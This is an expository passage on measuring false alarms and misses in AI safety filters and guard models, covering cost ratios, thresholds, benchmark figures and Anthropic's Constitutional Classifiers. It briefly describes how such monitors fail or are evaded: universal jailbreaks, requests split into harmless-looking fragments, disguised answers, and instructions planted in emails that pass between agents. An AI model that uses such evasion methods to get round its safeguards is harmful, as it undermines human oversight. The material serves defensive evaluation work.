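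OpenAI made this objection the basis of a training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead penalizes output that breaks the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. A helpful answer can include explaining what the model will not do and offering a safer alternative. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and reported that, compared with refusal training, it improved safety, especially on dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful applications), made the remaining failures less severe, and made answers considerably more helpful.

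If those results hold generally, they reflect an improvement in the detector's curve rather than a move along it, since both errors became less serious. They are also evidence against treating the OR-Bench correlation as a law. But OpenAI measured safety and helpfulness on graded scales, so its results can't be converted directly into miss and false-alarm rates to compare with those of XSTest or FORTRESS.

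Comparisons between models can change depending on whether partial refusals are counted. In XSB, DeepSeek-R1 declined 3.9% of safe prompts, 1.2% fully and 2.7% partially. Qwen2-VL declined seven times as often as DeepSeek-R1 when both kinds are counted, and almost twenty times as often when only full refusals are. Rubrics like those of FORTRESS handle harmful prompts better because they can record partial failure, such as a reply that fails two questions out of six. For harmless prompts, FORTRESS only counts refusals, so a vague, useless answer is scored as a success.

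A graded scale still requires a choice between the two errors, which become too much detail for one person and too little for another. The size of the penalty for each violation serves the same function as λ. Some information also cannot be split into safe and harmful parts. For example, a warning about which cleaners never to mix is useful both to someone avoiding toxic fumes and to someone trying to produce them, because it identifies the dangerous combination.

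Explaining a refusal in more detail can also create risk. Anthropic's reviewers found that Claude Opus 5 explained its refusals more than its predecessor did, which they considered an improvement, but it occasionally explained too much. When it declined to help coordinate fake social media posts, its explanation could help the user anticipate how platforms detect them. A benchmark that records only whether the model refused or complied would score that reply as a correct refusal.

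### What developers publish

Developers now often report both sides for their own models in release documents. The Opus 5 system card has one table for harmful requests and another for benign requests that touch on sensitive subjects, both covering the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. The first table gives the share of replies that did not assist the harm, and the second gives the share of refusals. Subtracting the first figure from 100% gives the miss rate.

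| Model | Miss rate, developer interface | Over-refusal, developer interface | Miss rate, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | not offered | not offered |

As on FORTRESS, the models' ranking depends on which error is counted. On the Claude.ai website, Sonnet 5 has the fewest misses and the most false alarms. On the developer interface, where customers use the model without Anthropic's product instructions, Opus 5 has the most misses of the five models Anthropic compares, and Fable 5 has the lowest false-alarm rate, at 0.01%. Mythos 5 has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than Opus 5, so not every difference between models is a trade-off between the two errors.

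Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 has 1.12 percentage points more misses and 0.26 points fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on λ, the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm. On a test split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, λ would have to be below about 0.23, which means a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss. If one request in ten thousand is harmful, and these rates held in real traffic, the threshold would rise to about 2,300. Anthropic does not state a λ. Its summary describes the harmless response rates as high and the over-refusal rates as among the lowest of any recent model, and the detailed section adds that Opus 5 was slightly behind recent models on harmful requests.

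Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards it adds in production, such as real-time probes, so the 0.09% excludes any harmless requests those safeguards would block. The difference between the developer interface and Claude.ai also cannot be attributed to the website's instructions alone, because the developer figures for Opus 5 combine runs with and without extended thinking, while Claude.ai always has thinking switched on.

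The company Writer instead used an outside benchmark, FORTRESS, to score both sides for its model Palmyra x6. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) reverses the benchmark's scales so that higher is better. A system message that Writer's service automatically adds to each conversation raised the score on adversarial prompts from 58.4 to 67.0. With the message, the model answered 96.4% of the benign prompts.

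Because the test is public, outsiders can repeat this measurement more easily than one based on Anthropic's internal prompts. The numbers are still not directly comparable with Scale AI's leaderboard, because Writer used a single judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, instead of the panel of three. Still, the benign score cannot have started above 100, so the message added at most 3.6 points of false alarms while raising the safety score by 8.6 points. On an evenly split test, that tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a miss is at least half as bad as a false alarm.

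## Guard models with similar scores and opposite errors

A guard model makes the same two errors as the chatbot it protects, but its errors are easier to count because it either flags each item or lets it through. Developers tend to advertise guard models with a single score, which can hide how often the model makes each error. In *Exstill* (2026), a vendor tested its own guard against four public ones on 72,229 items. The vendor's guard came within a point of the strongest rival, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on F1. But it flagged only 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, less than half the rival's rate.

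### The same items for every model

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured the two errors separately. Hu drew about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven existing safety benchmarks. The items include requests to a chatbot in XSTest, short descriptions of moral and immoral actions in Ethics, and statements about social groups in ToxiGen. Hu tested six general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download, four dedicated guard models, and three other models for reference. Every model got the same items and the same instruction to choose option A to flag the item or option B to leave it alone, and to state a confidence.

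Two of the general-purpose models made opposite kinds of errors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama flagged a ToxiGen item in which a person says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. OLMo missed another ToxiGen item, which says, without using a slur, that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

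Few buyers would choose either model, since their accuracies are 54% and 68%. The direction of the errors matters more when two models are both good. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B have accuracies of 85.6% and 86.4%, but gpt-5.4-mini has a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4%, while Qwen2.5-32B has 18.6% and 8.7%. With about 700 items of each kind, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.8 points in accuracy. It is very unlikely to produce gaps of 9 and 11 points in the separate rates. (Hu keeps both models out of the main ranking. Part of the Qwen run used a compressed version of the model, and the OpenAI model is a single-run reference.)

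Under the expected-cost formula, Qwen2.5-32B is the better choice only when λ, which measures how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, is above 0.83 × (1 − π)/π. If half of all items are harmful (π = 0.5), the threshold is 0.83, so Qwen is slightly better when the two errors are equally bad. If 5% are harmful, a miss has to be about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and if 1% are, about 82 times.

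These error profiles hardly changed when Hu repeated runs with different random seeds, and dropping any one benchmark left the models' ranking by error direction intact. But when Hu swapped which letter meant "flag" and which meant "do not flag", for four models on three benchmarks, the more common error changed in four of the twelve cases. On Ethics, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Some of its apparent leniency must therefore be a bias toward the letter B. A deployer who writes a new prompt for one of these models should measure both rates again.

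A model's mix of errors also depends on the kind of content. Mistral-7B, which over-flags on average, missed 38% of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a set of chatbot exchanges, and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. On ToxiGen, it missed no harmful statements and flagged 61% of the harmless ones.

Hu's dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but two of them missed a lot:

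| Guard model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The figures leave out Ethics because these guards screen content and do not judge the morality of actions. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlap with the benchmarks that share their names. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are items its developers never meant it to catch.

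The same guards show different error patterns on other tests. *TRACE* (2026) ran 18 guard models on prompts, written reasoning and final answers. It found that the ShieldGemma models flagged harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content, the reverse of Hu's result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the Llama Guard family raised almost no false alarms, as in Hu's test, but missed between 78% and 96% of harmful prompts. "Over-flags" and "under-flags" therefore describe a model on a particular test, with a particular prompt and threshold.

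Labeling errors in benchmarks also affect a guard's measured error rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an audit of the HaloGuard model's apparent failures on public benchmarks, which found that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless items mislabeled as harmful, such as obvious hyperbole. The model's developers did the audit and had an interest in that conclusion. Still, if even half of their corrections are right, benchmarks that label cautiously are making guards look more lenient than they are.

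### When flagging nothing is cheaper

Hu also uses the expected-cost formula to map which model has the lowest expected cost for each combination of base rate and cost ratio. The map omits two trivial programs. One flags nothing and has an expected cost of πλ per item, because it misses everything harmful. The other flags everything and has an expected cost of 1 − π per item. The table below adds both programs to Hu's published rates and gives the expected cost per 100 items, in units of one false alarm.

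| Model | False alarms | Misses | π = 5%, λ = 1 | π = 5%, λ = 10 | π = 50%, λ = 1 | π = 50%, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 18.1 | 22.0 | **13.7** | 52.8 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 10.2 | 18.9 | 14.6 | 101.9 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 6.7 | **17.9** | 15.3 | 127.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 26.2 | 29.6 | 17.4 | 51.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.5% | 20.8% | 16.7 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 112.3 |
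| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 15.7 | 27.4 | 20.6 | 138.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 38.8 | 43.4 | 25.3 | 71.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.0 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 275.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 80.9 | 84.4 | 46.3 | 80.9 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | **5.0** | 50.0 | 50.0 | 500.0 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 50.0 | **50.0** |

Each of the four settings has a different winner, and two of the winners are programs that don't use the item's content. When 5% of items are harmful and the errors are equally bad, flagging nothing beats every model. A program that flags nothing makes five mistakes per 100 items, one for each harmful item. The best model in that column, gpt-4.1-mini, catches 3.8 of the five harmful items but also flags 5.4 of the 95 harmless ones, so it adds more mistakes than it removes.

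A model beats flagging nothing when λ times its recall is greater than (1 − π)/π times its false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 5%, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so with λ = 1 the recall has to be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. It is 13 times for gpt-4.1-mini and nearly 14 times for Llama Guard 3, and none of the other three dedicated guards reaches 19 either. On a balanced test, recall only has to exceed the false-alarm rate, which it does even for Llama-3.1-8B. A balanced test can therefore give a good score to a model that would be worse than flagging nothing where harmful content is rare.

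With λ = 10 and half of all items harmful, by contrast, misses are so common and count so heavily that flagging everything gives a weighted error of 50.0, slightly lower than Gemma-2-9B's 51.1.

It would be wrong to conclude that a platform with 5% harmful content should switch moderation off. Equal costs are an odd assumption for most platforms, and at λ = 10 every model in the table except Llama-3.1-8B beats flagging nothing. False-alarm rates also depend heavily on how difficult the harmless items are. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 30% of the harmless items from BeaverTails but only 6% of those from ToxiChat, a set of online dialogue. Real harmless traffic is probably easier than either, so the 5% columns reweight a hard test and do not forecast what would happen in use. (Even 6% would be slightly too high in the first of them.)

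Comparing the models with the trivial programs changes one of Hu's recommendations, that OLMo-2-7B is the preferred model when harmful content is rare. At π = 5% and λ = 1, OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the six main models, but its loss is more than twice that of flagging nothing. OLMo beats flagging nothing only when λ passes about 4.1, and by then Qwen2.5-32B already beats OLMo. Qwen overtakes OLMo first at every base rate, so no combination of π and λ makes OLMo the best choice at its published error rates.

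A standard remedy is to build the comparison into the score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends dividing a system's expected cost by that of the better trivial program. A result above 1 means that always giving the same answer would work better than using the system. In the table, gpt-4.1-mini gets 1.33 in the first setting and 0.36 in the second, although the model is the same in both.

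Ferrer adds that a result above 1 shows something has gone wrong at the decision stage, because a well-chosen threshold can always bring it down to 1 or below. This applies to Hu's models, which choose the more probable of two letters and so use a threshold of 0.5. The table therefore compares operating points more than the underlying detectors. Hu argues that the choice of model sets the balance between the errors, since correcting a model's confidence does not alter its decisions. That claim is too strong, because a deployer who can see the probabilities can change the balance by moving the threshold.

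Such a deployer would first need to correct the model's confidence. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and Hu reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by rescaling the scores with a single number per model. The rescaling leaves every score on the same side of 0.5, but it makes thresholds such as 0.1 or 0.01 correspond roughly to actual probabilities. OpenAI does not reveal the option probabilities of gpt-5.4-mini, so its users cannot change its balance of errors by moving the threshold.

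### The cost ratio inside each headline score

Any single-number score implies a relative weight for the two errors, even if λ is never reported. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so it corresponds to λ = 1 whatever the test's base rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless items not flagged, so it ranks systems the same way as the Youden index and corresponds to the same λ, (1 − π)/π.

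Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal on a test where half the examples are harmful, so the assumption is easy to overlook. If a company uses Hu's accuracy column to pick Qwen2.5-32B over gpt-5.4-mini for a service where 5% of messages are harmful, it is in effect treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

Balancing a test set is still a good way to collect data. Hu did it so that a model could not look strong by flagging everything, and balancing also lets a small test measure both rates with similar precision. The problem is averaging the two rates afterwards. Ferrer advises leaving the test data as they are, measuring each rate, and putting the base rate expected in use into the cost formula.

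F1 is harder to interpret, because the cost ratio it assumes depends on how good the detector is. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out the rule. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × (harmful items flagged) / (all harmful items + all flagged items).

Flagging one more item that is harmful with probability p adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. The fraction rises only if 2p is greater than its current value. So for a calibrated classifier, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can achieve.

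Setting that threshold equal to 1/(1 + λ) gives λ = 2/F1 − 1. λ is 1 for a perfect detector, 3 if the best achievable F1 is 0.5, and 19 if it is 0.1. If two developers both maximise F1 on the same data, the one with the worse detector will therefore weigh misses more heavily. The table shows the assumptions behind each score for a detector whose best F1 is 0.6 on data with 5% harmful items.

| Score to maximise | Best threshold | In the example | Implied λ in the example |
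|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1 | half the best F1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | π | 0.05 | 19 |

The best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it cannot exceed 0.5, and F1 therefore cannot weight a false alarm more heavily than a miss. A classifier that has learned nothing gets its best F1 by flagging everything, however rare harm is. Whether an item should be flagged can also depend on the rest of the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1, which should be flagged if every other item scores lower. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is near 2/3 and the threshold near 1/3, so the same item should pass.

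A program that flags everything can also get a high F1 score. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluated a security product on 12,111 prompts from 16 benchmarks. A program that always answered "attack" would have had an F1 score of 84.4% on those prompts, and someone who saw only that score might think it was a decent detector. The F1 formula implies that about 73% of the prompts were attacks.

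Their results also show that F1 gives little guidance on where to put the threshold. They split the data into five parts, held out each part in turn, and chose the threshold that maximised F1 on a slice of the remaining data. The chosen thresholds ran from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 on the held-out parts stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. If the scores are calibrated, those thresholds correspond to values of λ from 4 down to about 0.5. It seems fairer to conclude that F1 barely distinguishes between these thresholds than to call them tightly clustered, as Goehausen and Sousa do. Their main practice is better, because they set one threshold for all 16 benchmarks with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. They criticise competitors who tune a threshold for each benchmark or do not disclose it.

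F1 can refer to more than one score. Hu ranks models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for finding harmful items with the F1 for finding harmless ones, and OLMo gets 0.64 to Llama's 0.44. Ordinary F1 on harmful items, calculated from the models' average error rates, reverses the order, with about 0.67 for Llama and 0.59 for OLMo. A program that flags everything would also get 0.67. Ferrer explains that when two systems have the same expected cost, F1 is higher for the one that flags more, whether or not the extra flags are correct. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises against both kinds of F1 and recommends expected cost instead.

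### Thresholds that do not carry over

A developer can choose a threshold that reflects how much worse one kind of error is than the other, but the threshold may no longer reflect that judgment after the model, the data or the surrounding system changes.

The most common example is the default threshold of 0.5. On the 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, two guards had their best F1 at a threshold near 0.1. Flagging everything on a test that is about half harmful gives an F1 of about two thirds, so by the rule from Lipton and colleagues, the best threshold for a calibrated guard could not be much below one third. These guards' scores are therefore too low, since they give 0.1 to items that are harmful at least a third of the time. A deployer who leaves the threshold at 0.5, thinking that it treats the errors equally, accepts many misses to avoid a few false alarms.

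Lowering the threshold doesn't help with every guard. Changing it had little effect on Google's general-purpose Gemma-3 27B, which was used as a guard without extra training and tended to over-flag at every setting. The benchmark also has a "sensitive" label for items on which annotators disagreed, such as criticism of the Thai royal family. A well-calibrated guard should score these items in the middle, but the three models examined usually rated them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. The benchmark counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful, so flagging a sensitive prompt is a false alarm and passing a sensitive response is a miss.

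A guard can miss most harmful items at a low false-alarm rate even when its F1 is close to another guard's. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the direct guard and the reasoning guard had F1 scores of 77.3 and 76.6 on five sets of text responses and one set with images, but the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When more than 1% of harmless items share the top score with harmful ones, a threshold strict enough to exclude those harmless items also excludes nearly all the harmful ones.

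Running the reasoning guard several times and counting its votes probably wouldn't do much to recover a graded score, because repeating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. When the direct guard checked answers after each sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, so a threshold chosen for whole answers is likely to be too low for checking after every sentence.

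Other studies show the same pattern. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning can raise accuracy while lowering recall at strict false-alarm rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) examined detectors for prompt injection, which is text that inserts unauthorized instructions into a model's input. Several detectors with high AUROC lost much of their advantage at low false-alarm rates, and some caught almost nothing at the strictest rates. Measuring recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, as researchers also do for lie detectors, would have revealed this weakness.

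A threshold may also fail because the harmless items change. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a filter for AI agents that handle email. An attacker can plant an instruction in one email and have each agent pass it on, so the filter flags replies that closely resemble the stored emails. Xiao counted a reply as harmful if it made the next two agents carry out the planted instruction, which in this test was a harmless sum. With the default threshold of 0.5 and replies written by the model gpt-6-luna, the filter missed 8 of 19 harmful replies and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate ones. Most of the false alarms copied text because the user had asked for a quotation or a reused template.

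Xiao then raised the threshold until the filter flagged none of another 192 legitimate replies. At that threshold, the filter still raised false alarms on requests with new wording and emails in a new format. It flagged 15 of 192 replies from gpt-6-luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from a second model, gpt-6.1-sol (35.9%). It also caught only one of the 19 harmful replies. Half of the legitimate tasks involved copying, which is surely more than in ordinary email, so the percentages would not apply to a real inbox.

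### When the model underneath changes

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence of drift. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, so it takes little compute to run as a guard but is tied to that model. Shire and Kim studied what happens when a developer updates the language model while the deployer leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged.

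They trained each probe on harmful and harmless prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran it with the same threshold on the updated model. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained five versions of each probe and repeated the split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times.

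In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-following version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. The earlier toy filter with ten requests shows how this can happen. Adding 0.25 to every score leaves the order of the requests unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.88. But it has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.25. With the threshold still set at 0.5, the filter now flags two harmless requests instead of one, and it catches all five harmful ones.

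Recall rose in the Mistral case too, from 40% to 79%, so whether the change did damage depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With 5% harmful prompts, the new operating point is better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about seven times as bad. With one harmful prompt in 10,000, a miss would have to be more than about 3,600 times as bad. Either way, the deployer would still believe that the filter flags 1% of harmless prompts.

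Another Mistral update, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the instruction-following model, had the opposite effect. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their former level, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. This failure is harder to notice, because users complain about refusals but seldom report what a filter lets through. The AUROC changed only from 0.978 to 0.973, so it again did not reveal the problem.

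Shire and Kim ran the study in two phases. In the first, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine cases, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in the other six. Six of the seven first-phase updates turned a base model into an instruction-following one, a bigger change than most deployers make to a running system, while the second phase mostly covered later updates. The type of update may not explain the whole difference, because the phases also differed in how the models received their prompts.

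Checks that use AUROC would not have caught these failures. All 18 cases pass a rule that marks a probe as stale if its AUROC drops by 0.05 or ends below 0.70. In a larger comparison across the layers of the first-phase models, that rule flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A check that rescored stored harmless prompts and estimated the new false-alarm rate from the average and spread of their scores flagged 91.8% of those cases and cleared 89.8% of the cases without such a change.

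To correct the false-alarm rate, Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. This required no new labels and brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine first-phase cases. It did not always restore recall, which in the worst case was 35%, down from 40% before the update. A deployer who stores only harmless prompts will not see this loss, because checking recall requires labelled harmful prompts.

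### Counting errors at the threshold

Even when the threshold stays where it should, a calculation error can make the published rates wrong. Xiao found such an error in the public results for DonkeyRail, which gave false-alarm rates for 21 versions of the filter at a threshold of 0.5. The code should have counted the harmless items that scored 0.5 or more. When no item scored exactly 0.5, it instead interpolated linearly between the nearest thresholds on the ROC curve.

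The mistake matters most for a filter with few distinct scores. One version makes a single yes-or-no split on one measure of text overlap, so it can give only two scores. A threshold at the lower score flags all the harmless items. A threshold at the higher score flags 1.5% of them, and so does any threshold between the two, because no items have scores in the gap. But the straight line rises steadily across the gap and gives 50% about halfway along, and the published rate was 0.500036. Direct counting gives 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%, with a recall of 99.7%.

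The published figure made a filter that appears excellent look useless on its own test data. The error was small for the version Xiao used in the email experiments, where the reported rate was 2.16% and the true rate was 1.93%. Direct counting changed the false-alarm rate in 19 of the 21 versions and at least one of the two rates in all 21. It didn't change the AUROC, so a reader who checked only that number would have found nothing wrong.

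A reader who knew the size of the test set could have caught the mistake without running any code. A false-alarm rate on 1,500 harmless items has to be a whole number divided by 1,500, but a rate of 0.500036 would require 750.054 false alarms.

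## Constitutional Classifiers and false alarms in ordinary traffic

Most published error rates for guard models come from labelled test sets. A company that runs a filter on a live service also has its users' real traffic, which is more relevant but unlabelled. Anthropic has published figures of both kinds for its Constitutional Classifiers. These are misuse classifiers, automated checks that block requests in a dangerous domain while people use a model. They are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

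The designers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a domain. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many difficult steps, so a single leaked answer wouldn't help an amateur much. With a universal jailbreak, the amateur could get the model's help through the whole process.

### Building a filter from written rules

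*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the blocked list covers obtaining, producing and weaponising tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed list includes household products and school chemistry. It also includes unrelated crimes such as counterfeiting, because this filter is meant to block only chemical-weapons content.

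A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for every category. The team translated and paraphrased them, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and used the results to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier scores Claude's answer as each token (a word or part of one) appears, and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold.

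The team chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits, much as Neyman and Pearson proposed. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the limits were 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals for longer conversations and a 5% false-alarm rate for single questions. On OR-Bench, the limit was 5 extra percentage points. Examples from the allowed list improved the detection of attacks by more than 40% because a filter that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without exceeding its limit.

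The labels already partly determined what counted as a false alarm. The input classifier's instructions require it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the message. Under this rule, refusing to help someone invent a secret alphabet for a children's party would count as correct, even though the request is harmless in the ordinary sense.

### From 44% to 0.38 points

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Sharma and colleagues built it to test whether a filter could withstand universal jailbreaks, and they put robustness first. About 183 active participants spent a combined total of an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would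 give.

The prototype filter refused nearly half of all users' requests, which made it impossible to deploy. An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the attacks that participants had used on the prototype. Because both kinds of error fell, the new version was a better detector, not just the same one with a higher threshold. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because participants had designed their attacks for the prototype.

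The best-known figures are for a third system, which covered only chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If all the extra refusals were false alarms, real attacks resembled the synthetic ones, and one request in 10,000 was harmful, the classifiers would be worth using for anyone who thinks a miss is at least 47 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would dispute that ratio when a miss could help someone build a chemical weapon.

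The 0.38-point increase was measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic called the increase statistically insignificant. It calculated a 95% error bar for each system's refusal rate using the standard error for a proportion, √(r(1 − r)/5,000). If Claude alone refused 1% of conversations, the refusal rates in two separate samples of this size would have to differ by slightly more than 0.42 points to pass the usual significance test, so a difference of 0.38 points would not pass.

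That test is probably too weak here, because both refusal rates appear to come from the same 5,000 conversations, and adding a filter can create refusals but hardly remove any. The 19 extra refusals are then direct evidence of an increase, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The sample was too small to measure the increase precisely, but it gives little reason to think the increase was zero.

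Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, initially only against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a constitution with a middle category for uses that could be permissible but are also relevant to the threat. In the same document, Anthropic calls false alarms "inevitable" and promises to refine the filter as users report them.

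### A cheap check before an expensive one

Attackers found two general weaknesses in the older design. They could spread a request across harmless-looking fragments, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so they added an earlier check that uses less.

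The final system works in three steps:

1. While Claude writes, a linear probe reads the activations that Claude computes anyway and keeps a running score. The score averages over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word is not enough to raise it.
2. If the score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which the team made by fine-tuning a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody sees a refusal at this point.
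3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the result is high enough.

The team ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring live requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

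To see how the stages' errors combine, suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. The probe escalates 99% of the harmful requests and 5.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage then refuses 96% of the escalated harmful requests and 0.75% of the escalated harmless ones. All of these rates except the 5.5% are invented, but they reproduce the published totals.

| | Harmless | Harmful | Share that is harmful |
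|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Escalated by the probe | 54,995 | 99 | 0.18% |
| Refused after the second stage | 412 | 95 | 19% |

The two stages' false-alarm rates multiply to about 0.04% (5.5% × 0.75%), and their recall rates multiply to 95% (99% × 96%). The second stage therefore removes more than 54,000 false alarms but misses four more harmful requests. It cannot recover the harmful request that the probe let through, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

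Multiplying the two stages' rates works only if the second stage's rates hold for the requests that reach it. If a classifier that flags 0.1% of all harmless traffic ran behind this probe and the two made mistakes independently, the combined rate would be 0.0055%. If the probe escalated every request the classifier would flag, the combined rate would stay at 0.1%.

Independent mistakes help attackers, who have to fool only one of the two stages. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the external classifier agreed less about jailbreak attempts than two external classifiers did. Averaging the probe and classifier scores in the second stage helps, since a high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score, but it doesn't catch attacks that the probe never escalates.

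Google DeepMind uses a similar design against requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, its researchers Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold using a weight of 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and 5 for the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, so the relative weight of individual mistakes depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a single miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rate on legitimate security questions had a weight of only 2, which affected only the final test score because the data used to set the threshold contained no such questions.

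### What the refusal rate counts

Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries" and calls it an 87% drop from the original system. Both statements need correcting. Cunningham and colleagues define the figure as the proportion of queries refused and did not separate the harmless ones, so it includes every attack that the system correctly blocked.

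In the example above, 95 of the 507 refusals are correct. With the same total refusal rate of 0.05%, nearly all the refusals could be correct if harmful requests were five times as common, and all would be false alarms if there were no harmful requests. The rate would also rise in a week with more attackers and fall if the filter began to miss more of them. It does limit false alarms to at most about 500 per million requests.

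A correct block may be hard to define. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that the protections were not meant to block single, commonly available facts, although they often did. A reviewer could count such a refusal as a correct block of weapons information or as a false alarm.

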